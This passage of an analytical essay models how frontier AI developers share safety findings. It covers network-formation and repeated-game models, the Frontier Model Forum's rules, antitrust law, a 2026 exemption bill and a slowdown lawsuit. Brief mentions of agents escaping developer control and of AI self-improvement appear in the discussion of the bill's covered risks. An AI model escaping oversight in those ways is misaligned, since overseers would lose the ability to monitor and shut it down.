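In the example, A bears a cost of 0.12 for each of B's other links, even links to developers A has already told. This makes sense if the cost comes from B's divided attention, but it overstates the cost of lost secrecy, because B can't reveal to C something that C already heard from A.

Suppose instead that A loses 0.12 only when its partner has a link to a developer that A is not linked to. If all 15 links exist, no finding can leak to an unlinked developer, and each developer gets 5 × 0.30 = 1.50. The complete network is then both stable and efficient.

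The network with a group of four and a separate pair is still stable, however. If a developer in the pair linked with one in the group, it would gain 0.30 from the link but lose 0.36 by exposing its findings to the other three. The six developers together get only 4.2 in this network, compared with 9.0 in the complete one, so leakage now causes too few links instead of too many. The only thing we changed is whom a secret can leak to. No pair wants to form the first of the eight missing links, but all six developers would gain by signing a single agreement that created all eight at once.

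The Frontier Model Forum's arrangement resembles this second version. The forum announced in 2025 that sharing was restricted to its members, so a finding that goes to all six can't leak from one member to another, but it can still leak through members' links with outsiders, such as government agencies, suppliers and independent testers. The forum's plan to share with other developers would add more such links. A newcomer might bring valuable findings, but every existing member would have to trust it, and a member that didn't might share less with everyone.

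Kleinberg and Ligett (2010), in *Information-Sharing and Privacy in Social Networks*, studied an extreme case in which leakage is the only cost of a link. Both sides must consent to a link, and everyone who is connected, even indirectly, eventually learns everything about everyone else. In the simplest version, any two people are either friends, who each gain 1 from learning about each other, or enemies, who each suffer an unlimited loss. Stable networks split into separate groups that contain no enemies. A stable network always exists, and if no more than three people can coordinate their moves, at least one stable network is also the best for the whole population. If larger groups can coordinate, this is no longer guaranteed.

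A stable network may not exist when some friendships matter much more than others. Suppose that A and B are close friends, C and D are close friends, B and D are enemies, and all the other pairs are mildly friendly. In any stable network, A and B would have to be in one group and C and D in another. But A and C would then link with each other, because each would gain two more friends, and B and D would start receiving each other's information. The link benefits A and C, who formed it, and harms only B and D. B and D would break away rather than accept this, so no network is stable. Something similar could happen among developers if one developer's close partner began sharing with a company that the developer regards as hostile.

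### When leakage is only a risk

In practice, information is not always passed on. *Privacy-constrained network formation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2017) assumes that it passes along each further link with probability β. Each person decides whom to tell about themselves, gains something from each person they tell directly, and loses γ for each person who ends up knowing.

Leakage can make developers start and stop sharing indefinitely. Let γ be 1 and β be 0.4. Suppose A values sharing with B at 1.10, as B does sharing with C and C does sharing with A, while sharing in the opposite direction is worth only 0.80. A shares with B, then B shares with C, and each gains 0.10 from its own decision. But A's information now has a 40% chance of reaching C, which leaves A 0.30 worse off than if it told nobody, so it stops. C then starts sharing with A, which gives B the same problem, so B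 stops and A can safely start again. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that a settled pattern always exists if the valuable relationships don't form a loop like this, but may not exist if they do.

Leakage discourages some links but encourages others. Suppose β is 0.6, A already shares with B, and B shares with C. A's information has a 60% chance of reaching C anyway, so telling C directly adds only 0.4 to A's expected loss. If A values sharing with C at 0.5, it shares. It would have refused if B did not pass information on, because telling C would then have added 1 to its expected loss.

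When leakage is unlikely, people form only links that are worth more than the direct loss of privacy. When it is likely enough, everyone also shares with their partners' partners, and the network forms tightly linked clusters. In one nine-person example, where the less valuable links bring a benefit half as large as the privacy lost, the first pattern appears when the probability of leakage, β, is below about 29%, and the second when it is above 50%. These results again require that the valuable relationships contain no loops.

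Sharing in this model is one-way and doesn't need the recipient's consent. Leaving out consent is fairly realistic for one-way sharing between developers, because a developer would rarely refuse a free jailbreak report. It is less realistic for reciprocal links, where each side also has to consider what it gives away.

Leakage also makes findings hard to price. *Data Sharing Markets* (Rasouli and Jordan, 2021) showed that prices can support the best pattern of data sharing if the costs of sharing with different partners add up. With leakage they don't, because if A has told B, and B is likely to tell C, then telling C directly adds less to A's costs. The model also leaves out competition between the organisations that share, which is a large omission for developers.

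### Sharing with competitors who can profit from the information

*Revealing information* (Allmis, Pin and Vega Redondo, 2026) studies competing financial traders who can share what they know. At most one trader learns what an asset will be worth, and that trader decides whether to tell all of its partners or none. A partner is useful because it might be the one who learns the asset's value, but it is also another competitor who will trade on anything the informed trader reveals.

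The traders end up in separate cliques, groups in which everyone is linked with everyone else and nobody has a link outside. The trader most likely to receive information links with as many partners as it wants, starting with the next most likely to receive it. The remaining traders form a second clique in the same way, and so on. This is the only network that lasts when links need both sides' consent, any two traders can change their links together, and no two traders are equally likely to receive the information. It also removes the problem of partners passing information on, since everyone a partner could tell already has it.

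Bigger groups do not necessarily share more information. A trader reveals what it knows only when the news is neither very good nor very bad. By revealing mildly disappointing news, for example, it persuades its partners to buy less, which lowers the price it pays. With two linked traders, the lowest value that the informed one reveals is a fifth of the highest. With six, all linked, it is five ninths. The chance that the informed trader reveals anything eventually shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

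The FMF looks a little like the top clique. Its members must show that they can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, have a track record on safety, and intend to contribute. These requirements group together companies with more to share. But SpaceXAI probably has as much to share as some of the members, so this model does not explain its absence well.

The traders' market is also zero-sum, whereas all developers benefit if a finding prevents a disaster. The model is therefore a better guide to the sharing of information that is valuable mainly for competition, such as how far ahead an unreleased AI system is, than to the sharing of threat reports. It suggests that developers would be more willing to share news that makes rivals hold back than news that makes them compete harder.

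### Staff who change employer

Findings can also spread when employees change jobs. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI. Four of the FMF's six members have their headquarters in California, which generally does not enforce contracts that bar people from joining a competitor. If an engineer at B studies A's jailbreaks and then moves to C, C may learn about them without a link to A, even if the engineer still owes B a duty of confidentiality.

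A bears most of this cost and agreed to the link with B, so this case is closer to the standard assumption than leakage through B's other links is. A can estimate how many people at B will see a finding and how often B's staff leave, and include the risk in its own link cost. But the cost still depends on the rest of the network, because the engineer's move does A no harm if A has already shared the finding with C.

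A shared pool of findings makes each employee's departure more serious. An engineer who works with the FMF's collections of jailbreaks may know about flaws that several companies discovered, and all of them lose some secrecy if that person moves to a developer outside the forum. No case of this is publicly known. Such a move might also do some good, since the outside developer could use what the engineer knows to make its own models safer, which would benefit the public even if it did not benefit A.

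### Costs that a group pays once

Some costs come from linking a whole group of developers rather than any one pair. The FMF's sharing agreement took a year of legal groundwork, and the FMF also had to develop protocols and a secure system that all six members could use. Cutting one link would save almost none of this expense.

The running costs are small for companies of this size. The Frontier Model Forum reported operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. An equal split would have been $500,000 per member in 2025, although the forum hasn't published what each member pays. This money also funds work on biological risks, cybersecurity and safety frameworks, so the part that supports sharing is smaller. These figures exclude lawyers' and engineers' time at the member companies, which may well cost more.

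Set-up costs can stop a useful network from starting. Suppose a group must pay 3 to set up a sharing system, its members split this equally, and each link then brings each of its two parties 0.30.

| Members, all linked | Each member's gain from links | Share of the set-up cost | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 1.50 | −1.20 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 1.00 | −0.40 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| 6 | 1.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 |

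No pair would build the system on its own, so the empty network is stable, even though six developers together would gain a total of 6. They need an organisation that can bring in at least four of them at once, and the FMF played this role.

Once the system is set up, adding a member costs little, which gives the group a reason to expand. But the risk of leakage is a reason to stay small, and this may be part of why the forum's plan to share with other developers has been slow to produce any result.

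### The FMF's nine permitted uses

The Frontier Model Forum tries to limit leakage by restricting what members may do with each other's findings. It has published a list of nine permitted uses: threat detection, safe development of models, incident response, model evaluations, safeguards, safety research, safety guidance, monitoring, and vulnerability assessments. Most descriptions of these uses include a limit such as "for safety and security purposes only".

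Members may use findings only in the ways listed. B's sales staff may not show a customer A's jailbreak, and B's managers may not bring forward a product launch because A has warned them about what A's next model can do. B's engineers may not use A's findings just to make a model more capable.

The boundary is less clear when a change makes a model both safer and more attractive to customers. Under safe development, members may generate artificial training data to fix known safety gaps. Suppose A shares examples that help a model tell a legitimate biologist from an attacker. B can train on them for safety reasons and get a model that refuses fewer harmless questions, which customers will like. B has broken no rule, but A has helped a competitor. Safety classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous prompts or answers, raise the same issue. The forum's privacy notice gives them as an example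 of what its sharing framework is meant to cover, and a better classifier could also save B money.

The list covers what recipients do with findings but has no rule about passing them on. Members presumably can't pass them on freely, because the forum describes the exchange as confidential, and its privacy notice mentions confidentiality obligations for any personal data involved. The forum's public documents don't describe any audits of recipients or special rules for staff who leave. The forum has not published the agreement itself, which may contain such terms.

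A developer could probably detect some kinds of misuse. If B used A's jailbreak in a sales presentation, a customer might tell A. A could also send each partner a slightly different version of a document so it can trace a leak, although there is no sign that members do this.

Even then, A might struggle to prove that B had done anything wrong. Developers often find the same things independently, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in cryptography. If B uses a jailbreak that A reported in confidence, B can claim that its own testers found it first. A would need B's internal records to show otherwise.

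Misuse inside a company is even harder to catch. If A warns that its unreleased model is good at hacking, B's executives might shift computing power to a competing project the next day. They could have many other reasons, and might not be sure how much the warning influenced them. An auditor could check who had opened a file, but not whether its contents affected a manager's budget decision.

An independent auditor would still help with simpler breaches, such as copying a shared dataset into a commercial project. Rasouli and Jordan assume that participants in their data market share fully and truthfully, and suggest that an outside auditor could make this assumption realistic. Developers may object, because the auditor would have to see their training data and would become another possible source of leaks.

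### How well does the assumption fit each kind of finding?

Threat reports fit the assumption best. They reveal little about the sender's models, so most of their cost is staff time on both sides. A may even want B to pass a report on, because the same attackers might target B's other partners. Attackers might learn that A has spotted them, and this risk grows with the number of people who have seen the report.

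The assumption that only the two linked developers bear the costs fits jailbreaks fairly well once the developers of vulnerable models have patched them. Before then, each company that holds a working jailbreak is another place an attacker could steal it from. A theft would harm everyone with a vulnerable model, and the public, not only the pair that shared the jailbreak. This danger usually passes quickly because developers patch and replace their models often.

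A developer that shares an incident report mainly fears embarrassment and legal exposure. A single leak to a journalist may cause both, so the risk depends on how many people have read the report, and each of the recipient's other links may add readers. The sender bears most of the harm but can't estimate it by looking only at its own links.

The assumption holds for only part of the cost of sharing alignment methods. If A gives B a method that improves B's product, A can foresee the loss and compare it with what it gets in return. A has much less control over whether B's other partners or former employees also use the method. If A plans to publish the method anyway, it loses only a short head start.

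A model with a fixed cost per link fits warnings about dangerous capabilities worst. The important part of a warning may be simply that A's next model can do something no public model can, and anyone who hears this can repeat it in conversation without leaving a record. The information is useful to every rival, including those outside the forum, and no list of permitted uses can stop them from acting on it. If the warning also includes technical details, a leak could help attackers too. A developer deciding whether to warn one partner therefore has to consider everyone that partner might tell, which a fixed cost per link doesn't account for.

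## How much of the cost of sharing comes from competition law?

The cost of a link includes the risk of lawsuits, along with staff time and lost secrecy. Developers' main legal worry seems to be competition law (antitrust law in the US), which limits what competitors may arrange with each other. Nobody has measured how much it adds to the cost of a link. It probably adds little when two developers exchange jailbreaks, and a lot when they do anything that resembles an agreement about when to release a model or whom to serve.

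### Exchanging findings and agreeing to wait

The main US antitrust statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors can break it by exchanging information, even if they never agree on a price. If two developers told each other what they planned to charge next year, each could keep its price high without fear that the other would undercut it. Most safety findings, such as jailbreaks, don't create this problem because they contain no information about prices. Sharing a warning about a dangerous capability is riskier, because if the developer also mentions when it will release the model, a competitor can time its own launch so that the two compete less.

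Courts judge most exchanges of information under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. They treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, as illegal "per se", so a plaintiff does not have to prove that the agreement did harm. Just Security warns that an agreement to delay new models could resemble a restriction of output, which may be illegal per se.

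Safety is a weak defence for an agreement to limit competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety. Developers would depend on this defence if they agreed to delay new models, but they have little need for it when they only exchange a jailbreak, because they haven't promised to compete less.

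Companies also have less official guidance than before. In late 2024 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce antitrust law, withdrew the guidelines on collaboration among competitors that they had issued in 2000. A company can still ask either agency for an opinion on a particular plan, but according to Just Security the answer often takes months. That is too slow for an engineer who has found a flaw that attackers could use this week. The delay matters less for a standing arrangement such as the FMF's, which took a year to prepare.

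### What the developers did about distillation

The best-documented case of antitrust law limiting what developers discuss concerns adversarial distillation. OpenAI and Microsoft accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of this practice soon after it released its R1 model in January 2025, and Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of it in February 2026.

Developers could catch more of this copying if they pooled what they know. Suppose a company opens 100 accounts with each of three developers and asks a modest number of questions from each account. No single developer would see anything very unusual. If the three compared network addresses, they might find that one customer was behind all 300 accounts. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has suggested that developers share such addresses along with account details, patterns of behaviour and prompts in a scrambled form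 that allows matching.

On 6 April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced a plan to work together through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). They would detect and publicly report Chinese efforts to copy their models, according to *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington institute that studies national security.

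Two months later the forum's director, Chris Meserole, gave Congress a much less encouraging account. He testified that antitrust law had forced the forum to be fairly conservative even in discussing how to identify distillation, and added, "We have not had a conversation about how to counter it" (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*).

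The two accounts are compatible, because the April plan was about detecting and reporting distillation, and Meserole's "not" applied only to countering it. It is unclear whether any member had sent another a list of suspicious accounts by June, since the developers had announced a plan but Meserole described cautious conversations about methods. He was also speaking only for the forum. The three companies might have exchanged more outside it, although that would be odd after they had chosen the forum as their channel.

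Meserole did not explain what countering distillation would involve, but a lawyer would have reason to worry more about it. If A tells B that an account looks suspicious, B can investigate and decide for itself. But if A, B and C agree to cut off every customer that any of them flags, they are jointly refusing to serve someone, which can be an illegal boycott under antitrust law. The customer may also be a competitor, which makes the agreement look worse. Sharing large amounts of user data is also risky because companies use such data to set prices, as FDD points out.

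A developer can take some countermeasures without an agreement with a rival. Sandra Joyce, who runs Google's threat intelligence group, told the same hearing that in January her company had taken down a network of disguised internet connections. More than 500 groups had been using it, for distillation among other things. Other developers presumably benefited from the takedown too.

### The 2026 bill

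On 23 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, with two members of the House of Representatives, introduced a bill to reduce the legal risk. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* would exempt some cooperation from antitrust law if it addresses one of six risks:

- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or a company under their control, steals, distils or weaponises AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
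- AI gives substantial help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, such as the power grid, badly enough to affect security or public health.
- People substantially lose the ability to monitor, control or shut down an AI system.
- AI improves itself, or other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these outcomes.
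- Someone could gain unauthorised access to an AI system, either creating such a risk or acting for one of the four countries.

The bill has separate rules for sharing and for delay.

| | Sharing information or assistance | Agreeing to delay or limit a model |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to the government | None | Written notice to the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, in advance, describing the risk and the restriction |
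| Permitted purpose | Only to deal with a covered risk | Only to reduce covered risks |
| Who must prove good faith and purpose | The developers | The developers |
| Explicitly not protected | Price-fixing, dividing up markets, monopolisation, boycotts, exchanging price or cost information | No separate list |

Under either rule, no more than an "insubstantial part" of the cooperation may serve another purpose. A recipient must use what it learns for security and have reasonable internal controls against other uses. The FMF's list of permitted uses would be a start, but a developer would also need its own internal controls. If B misuses a finding, B loses the bill's protection, but A does not automatically lose it.

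The exemption is an affirmative defence, so a developer relying on it would have to show in court that it probably acted in good faith and for the permitted purpose. Even if the defence succeeds, the Attorney General can ask a court to stop the cooperation by showing that it is reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. This might apply to a warning that mainly prompted rivals to speed up.

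The exemption fits some kinds of safety finding better than others. It would probably cover a jailbreak that gets a model to help with a biological weapon, but not one that produces offensive jokes. A report of agents escaping their developer's control should qualify too. Alignment methods are a harder case, because a court might decide that improving the product was more than an insubstantial purpose of sharing them. Sharing outside the exemption would remain subject to existing law, which probably already allows developers to exchange jailbreaks.

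The sponsors modelled the bill on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. In 2014 the two antitrust agencies found that companies hesitated to share information about cyber threats because their lawyers advised against it. The agencies issued a joint statement that antitrust law should not prevent such sharing, but the statement left some doubt about information that reveals business details or affects prices. Congress passed the Act 20 months later. It protects companies that exchange certain cybersecurity information or help each other for cybersecurity purposes. According to Just Security, the Act probably changed the limits of the law very little but made them much clearer.

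The new bill uses the 2015 Act's central wording and several of its definitions, and extends them to AI risks. Its rule on coordinated delay goes much further and has no counterpart in the Act. The sponsors describe the Act as a success in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026). It is hard to know how much of the sharing since 2015 resulted from the Act, because growing cyber threats gave companies other reasons to cooperate.

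The bill does not appear to have passed either chamber by early December 2026. Senators had also tried a faster route through the annual defence bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that they had secured a narrow exemption in it earlier in the year. The exemption seems to have been dropped in later negotiations. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, described another proposal in October, which would direct the government's standards institute to help companies resist distillation. Technical guidance would not protect those companies from an antitrust suit.

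### The suit over slowing down

The developers' first big antitrust case over safety is about slowing AI development, not sharing safety findings. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow development together. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in a federal court in northern California, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

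The plaintiffs allege that the companies illegally agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They trace the coordination to a July statement in which senior employees of several developers asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress for an exemption.

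The list of defendants also suggests that the FMF's agreement is not the target. The defendants include SpaceXAI, which is not an FMF member, but not Amazon, Meta or Microsoft, which are.

The court does not appear to have ruled by early December. The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made an agreement, and public support for a proposal may not be enough. Amodei's essay had asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which suggests he did not think the companies could hold those conversations freely yet. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin work.

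The 2026 bill would probably not have protected a deal made this way, even if it had been law. The companies would have had to notify the Justice Department beforehand and describe a specific risk and restriction.

Even a suit that fails could discourage ordinary sharing. The defendants have to pay lawyers and may have to hand over internal messages. A lawyer defending a company against a charge of conspiring with its rivals will probably not want its engineers to have more calls with those rivals.

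### Do developers need an exemption?

Employees of leading developers, speaking off the record, often blame company lawyers' fears for the lack of cooperation, according to Just Security. It also quotes a 2024 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, which predicted that without guidance or a safe harbour (a legal provision that protects defined conduct from liability), cautious legal teams would block significant cooperation between ordinary employees. This is useful evidence about what lawyers tell engineers, though it comes from people who want the law changed.

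Others think the law already leaves enough room. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues this in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, which describes several existing routes for joint safety work with different degrees of legal protection. Most of the antitrust experts on a panel consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption, but many would welcome guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify standards that harm competition.

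However, the experts were answering a question about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, so their doubts are weak evidence about an exemption limited to exchanging findings.

Much of the political opposition also concerns slowing down. The companies requested a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, and in October 2026 the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (building barriers to keep competitors out), according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. This is consistent with the administration's promise in April to help companies coordinate against distillation.

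Senator Josh Hawley objected more broadly, telling a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies to let them collaborate, because they might collude and stifle competition. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the companies' request "a ruse" but still wanted safety talks to go ahead and proposed a way to structure them.

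An exemption could protect the largest developers from competition. They could agree on expensive safety standards and then persuade governments or customers to demand them from everyone. They could also share findings only among themselves, leaving smaller rivals with less secure models. The 2026 bill slightly reduces this second risk by protecting any two private organisations that share, not just members of the FMF, but a start-up would still have to find a willing partner and pay for internal controls. A pause alone would be unlikely to protect the largest developers, since it would give smaller rivals time to catch up.

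The two sides are closer on sharing than they seem. In his written testimony, Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under existing law, especially about distillation, and did not ask for an exemption. Many of the Chamber's experts also wanted guidance. The main weakness of guidance is that it covers only what the agencies intend to do. Private plaintiffs and state governments could still sue, as private plaintiffs did in the September case.

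### What legal risk does to the network

In the connections model, the two parties to a link bear its cost, but antitrust liability can fall on a whole group. A US court triples the damages that private plaintiffs prove, and can make any one participant in an illegal agreement pay the entire amount, with no right to make the others contribute.

Suppose an illegal agreement costs the customers of each participating developer 10. After tripling, the damages are 60 with two participants and 180 with six. Any one participant could have to pay the full amount, so each developer that joins adds 30 to the most that every other participant could have to pay. But if all participants are equally likely to end up paying, each pays 30 on average when the group loses, whatever the group's size.

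The average does rise if larger groups are more likely to lose in court. This is plausible because an agreement that covers most of a market can do more harm than one between two small companies. The 2000 guidelines reflected this idea, as the agencies would not normally object to most kinds of collaboration if the participants together held no more than a fifth of the market. Two start-ups might have met that test, but the six members of the FMF would probably have failed it.

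One pair's conduct can also create risk for the rest of a group. Suppose six developers share findings lawfully, and then A and B use the group's calls to discuss delaying their next models. The talks are worth 0.5 to each of them, but raise by one percentage point the chance that the whole group loses a lawsuit. If the damages would be 120, split equally among the six, each developer's expected loss rises by 0.2. A and B still gain 0.3 each, but the other four lose 0.8 between them, so the group is 0.2 worse off.

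The other four would not be liable just for belonging to the same group and might win their case, but they would still have to defend themselves. All six therefore have a reason to restrict what anyone may discuss, which could be why the FMF was so careful about distillation. These restrictions may also block useful and lawful conversations.

Leakage violates the assumption about link costs in a similar way. But while Congress can lower legal risk for every pair of developers at once, it can't make A comfortable with B knowing what A's next model can do.

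The effect of a change in the law depends on how close developers already are to forming a link. In the connections model with six developers and δ = 0.5, all 15 links are certain to form only if the link cost is below 0.25. Suppose the cost is 0.35. If 0.15 of this is legal risk, a complete exemption reduces the cost to 0.20 and the developers form every link. If only 0.05 is legal risk, the cost falls to 0.30 and the network may not change.

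### Legal fear or commercial reluctance?

A developer that would rather not help its rivals can cite legal risk as its reason for not sharing, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether that is the real reason. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI, one of the bill's supporters, hinted at this when he said that companies which can coordinate without legal risk "lose the excuse for staying silent".

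Comparing the kinds of findings developers share is a poor way to tell whether competition law or trade secrecy limits sharing. If developers share threat reports but withhold warnings about new capabilities, they may be protecting trade secrets. Legal caution could also explain this pattern, because information that reveals a company's plans carries more antitrust risk.

Distillation is a better test because the developers have a strong commercial reason to act together against it. Each loses business when a competitor copies its model and sells the result cheaply or gives it away. If they still haven't discussed joint countermeasures, antitrust law is a likely explanation, though a developer might also prefer to keep its detection methods secret and let distillers move on to a rival. Still, this is the strongest available evidence that antitrust law has prevented some cooperation.

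But legal doubt clearly did not stop FMF members from exchanging ordinary findings such as vulnerabilities and test results. The members signed their agreement in March 2025, only a few months after the agencies withdrew their guidelines, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models that summer. The forum had done much of its legal work before the withdrawal, so the timing is not decisive evidence that competition law adds little to the cost of sharing such findings.

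Fear of competition law is also a weak explanation for SpaceXAI's absence from the forum. Six competitors' lawyers have already accepted the sharing agreement, and adding a seventh company should raise few new questions. SpaceXAI's leader was willing to publicly endorse a joint slowdown, which is legally much riskier than exchanging jailbreaks. Legal fear is a more believable explanation for the absence of start-ups.

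Researchers could learn more by looking at what developers share with organisations that are not their competitors. Antitrust law has little bearing on a developer that sends a finding to a government agency or an independent tester. If the developer withholds the same kinds of finding from these organisations as from its competitors, it probably does so for commercial reasons or because it fears publicity or some other legal problem.

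Company records would be more direct evidence, because they would show how often engineers asked to contact a rival, how often lawyers refused, and whether managers looked for a legally safer way to share or dropped the idea. A request to the agencies for an opinion would also be informative, since a company that badly wanted a link would have good reason to ask.

If Congress passes the bill, the developers' behaviour afterwards will provide another test of whether legal fear limits sharing. If it does, we would expect FMF members to begin discussing how to counter distillation soon after, and some smaller developers to form their first links. If neither happened within a year, commercial reluctance would be the more likely obstacle. The result would be harder to interpret if the bill passed just after a major accident, because the accident alone might persuade developers to share more.

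## Can a sharing agreement last while few findings pass through it?

A sharing agreement can last for years while almost nothing passes through it, because members decide whether to sign separately from what to send. The models so far mostly describe which links form, and they assume that every link delivers information. But under a voluntary agreement such as the FMF's, a link delivers only what each member decides to send.

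Suppose membership costs a developer 0.05 a quarter in fees and staff time, and is worth 0.10 in goodwill from regulators and customers. Every member then gains 0.05 by staying, so all 15 links among six members would be stable even if no findings passed along them. Leaving is also much more conspicuous than sharing nothing. Journalists would notice if Meta left the forum, but probably not if it went a year without sending a finding.

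### Sharing as a repeated exchange

Suppose developers A and B each make one finding a quarter that would help the other. Receiving a finding adds v = 1 to a developer's payoff, and giving one subtracts r = 0.6, mostly because of lost secrecy. Each gains 0.4 a quarter if both share, but if only A shares, A loses 0.6 and B gains 1. In any single quarter, each does better by withholding its finding, whatever the other does.

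A and B may still share if they care enough about later quarters. Let w be the weight a developer puts on the next quarter, so that if w is 0.9, a gain of 1 next quarter is worth 0.9 today. Suppose each developer keeps sharing until it notices the other withholding, and then stops for good. If withholding is always noticed, A saves 0.6 by withholding once but gives up 0.4 in every later quarter. That future loss is worth

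0.4 × (w + w² + w³ + …) = 0.4w/(1 − w).

Sharing lasts if the loss is at least as large as the saving, which requires w to be at least 0.60. In general, the condition is (v − r)w/(1 − w) ≥ r, which simplifies to w ≥ r/v.

However, B will often fail to notice. It doesn't know what A has found, and a quiet quarter may only mean that A found nothing. If B notices with probability q, A's expected loss is q times as large, and the condition becomes

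q(v − r)w/(1 − w) ≥ r, or w ≥ r/(r + q(v − r)).

With q = 0.25, w must be at least 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. (If withholding once doesn't pay, withholding repeatedly doesn't either, since A faces the same choice every quarter.)

| Chance that B notices withholding | Lowest w at which sharing lasts |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 0.86 |
| 0.10 | 0.94 |
| 0.05 | 0.97 |

False alarms make the exchange harder to sustain. Suppose it has a 10% chance of ending after an honest quarter, because one partner wrongly suspects the other, and a 35% chance after A withholds. Withholding still adds 25 percentage points to the risk, but w must now be at least 0.94, because A gains less from protecting an exchange that may end anyway.

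Even a very high w makes sharing possible but does not guarantee it. If A expects B to send nothing, A loses 0.6 by sending a finding, so mutual silence can also last indefinitely. An agreement may help by giving each developer a reason to expect the other to start sharing.

A race lowers w, because w depends on both patience and the chance that the exchange will continue. Suppose a developer values a guaranteed gain next quarter at 0.95 of the same gain today, but sees a 10% chance each quarter that one of the two will pull so far ahead that it no longer needs the other. Then w is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, just below the threshold when withholding is noticed a quarter of the time (q = 0.25), so the two would not share. They would still share if withholding were always noticed. A race can also raise r, since a head start is worth more when the finish seems close. If r is 0.8, the threshold at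 q = 0.25 rises to 0.94.

In the model, developers may also share some kinds of finding but not others. Suppose A loses 0.1 by sharing a threat report, and B notices a quarter of the time when A withholds one. Developers will then share these reports if w is at least 0.31. A loses 0.6 by sharing a warning about a dangerous capability, and B has perhaps a 5% chance of noticing a withheld one, since B can't see A's unreleased models. Developers will share these warnings only if w is at least 0.97, so at w = 0.8 they would share threat reports but not warnings.

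B could threaten to stop sharing everything if it caught A withholding a warning. A would then risk losing 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 per quarter, which at w = 0.8 is worth 5.2 today. But if B had only a 5% chance of noticing, A's expected loss would be 0.26, less than the 0.6 it saves by withholding the warning. If B noticed 25% of the time, the expected loss would be 1.3, and A would send the warning. In this example, better detection does more for sharing than a harsher penalty.

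### Findings that build on each other

Competitors may also share without a threat of punishment if each one's ideas depend on the other's. Suppose A has an idea worth 1 to it, and B can improve on the idea only if A reveals it. B finds an improvement with probability p and passes it back. A may then improve on that, and so on. Each improvement is worth b times the one before. A and B compete for a fraction m of their customers, and A earns nothing extra from those customers once B has the same ideas.

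If A keeps the idea, it gains 1. If it shares, the expected value of the whole chain is 1 + pb + (pb)² + … = 1/(1 − pb), but A earns this only on the fraction 1 − m of its customers. So A shares if (1 − m)/(1 − pb) ≥ 1, or pb ≥ m. With p = 0.5 and b = 0.9, the two would share if they competed for no more than 45% of their customers. Developers that sell similar chatbots and coding tools to the same companies might well compete for more than that.

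Passing an idea on to a third company is harder still. When B starts talking to C, it reveals everything it worked out with A in the hope of getting one more improvement back. If B competes with each of A and C for a fifth of its customers, and p and b are as before, it will tell C about a chain of two ideas but not a chain of three. The most developed ideas therefore tend to stay with the few companies that produced them.

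Alignment methods probably fit this model well, because a second team can often improve a technique. Threat reports may fit too, since B can tell A where the same attacker went next. B has much less to send back after a warning about a dangerous capability, unless it has a similar AI model.

### Does sharing make companies spend less on security?

How many findings developers can share depends on how hard they search for them. Two models of computer security differ on whether sharing makes firms search more or less.

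In the first, *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003), Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn considered two firms that each choose how much to spend on preventing a breach. When one firm shares information, part of its spending also protects the other. In the simplest version, a dollar of protection from the partner protects a firm as much as a dollar of its own spending.

Suppose two firms would each spend 100 on security if they shared nothing. If an outside body makes both share half of what they learn, each cuts its spending to about 67 and gets the equivalent of 33 from the other. Each is then as secure as before at two thirds of the cost. The incentives change if one firm secretly reneges or chooses to share nothing.

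| | A spends | B spends |
|---|---|---|
| Neither shares | 100 | 100 |
| Both share half | 67 | 67 |
| Only B shares half | 50 | 100 |

In the last row, as in the model, B knows that A isn't sharing. B therefore spends 100 to protect itself, and A benefits from half of that. A saves 17 compared with sharing. Sharing has no direct cost to A here, not even lost secrecy. A loses by sharing only because B then spends less and has less to send back. Gordon and colleagues proved that if firms can choose how much to share, the only equilibrium is for both to share nothing.

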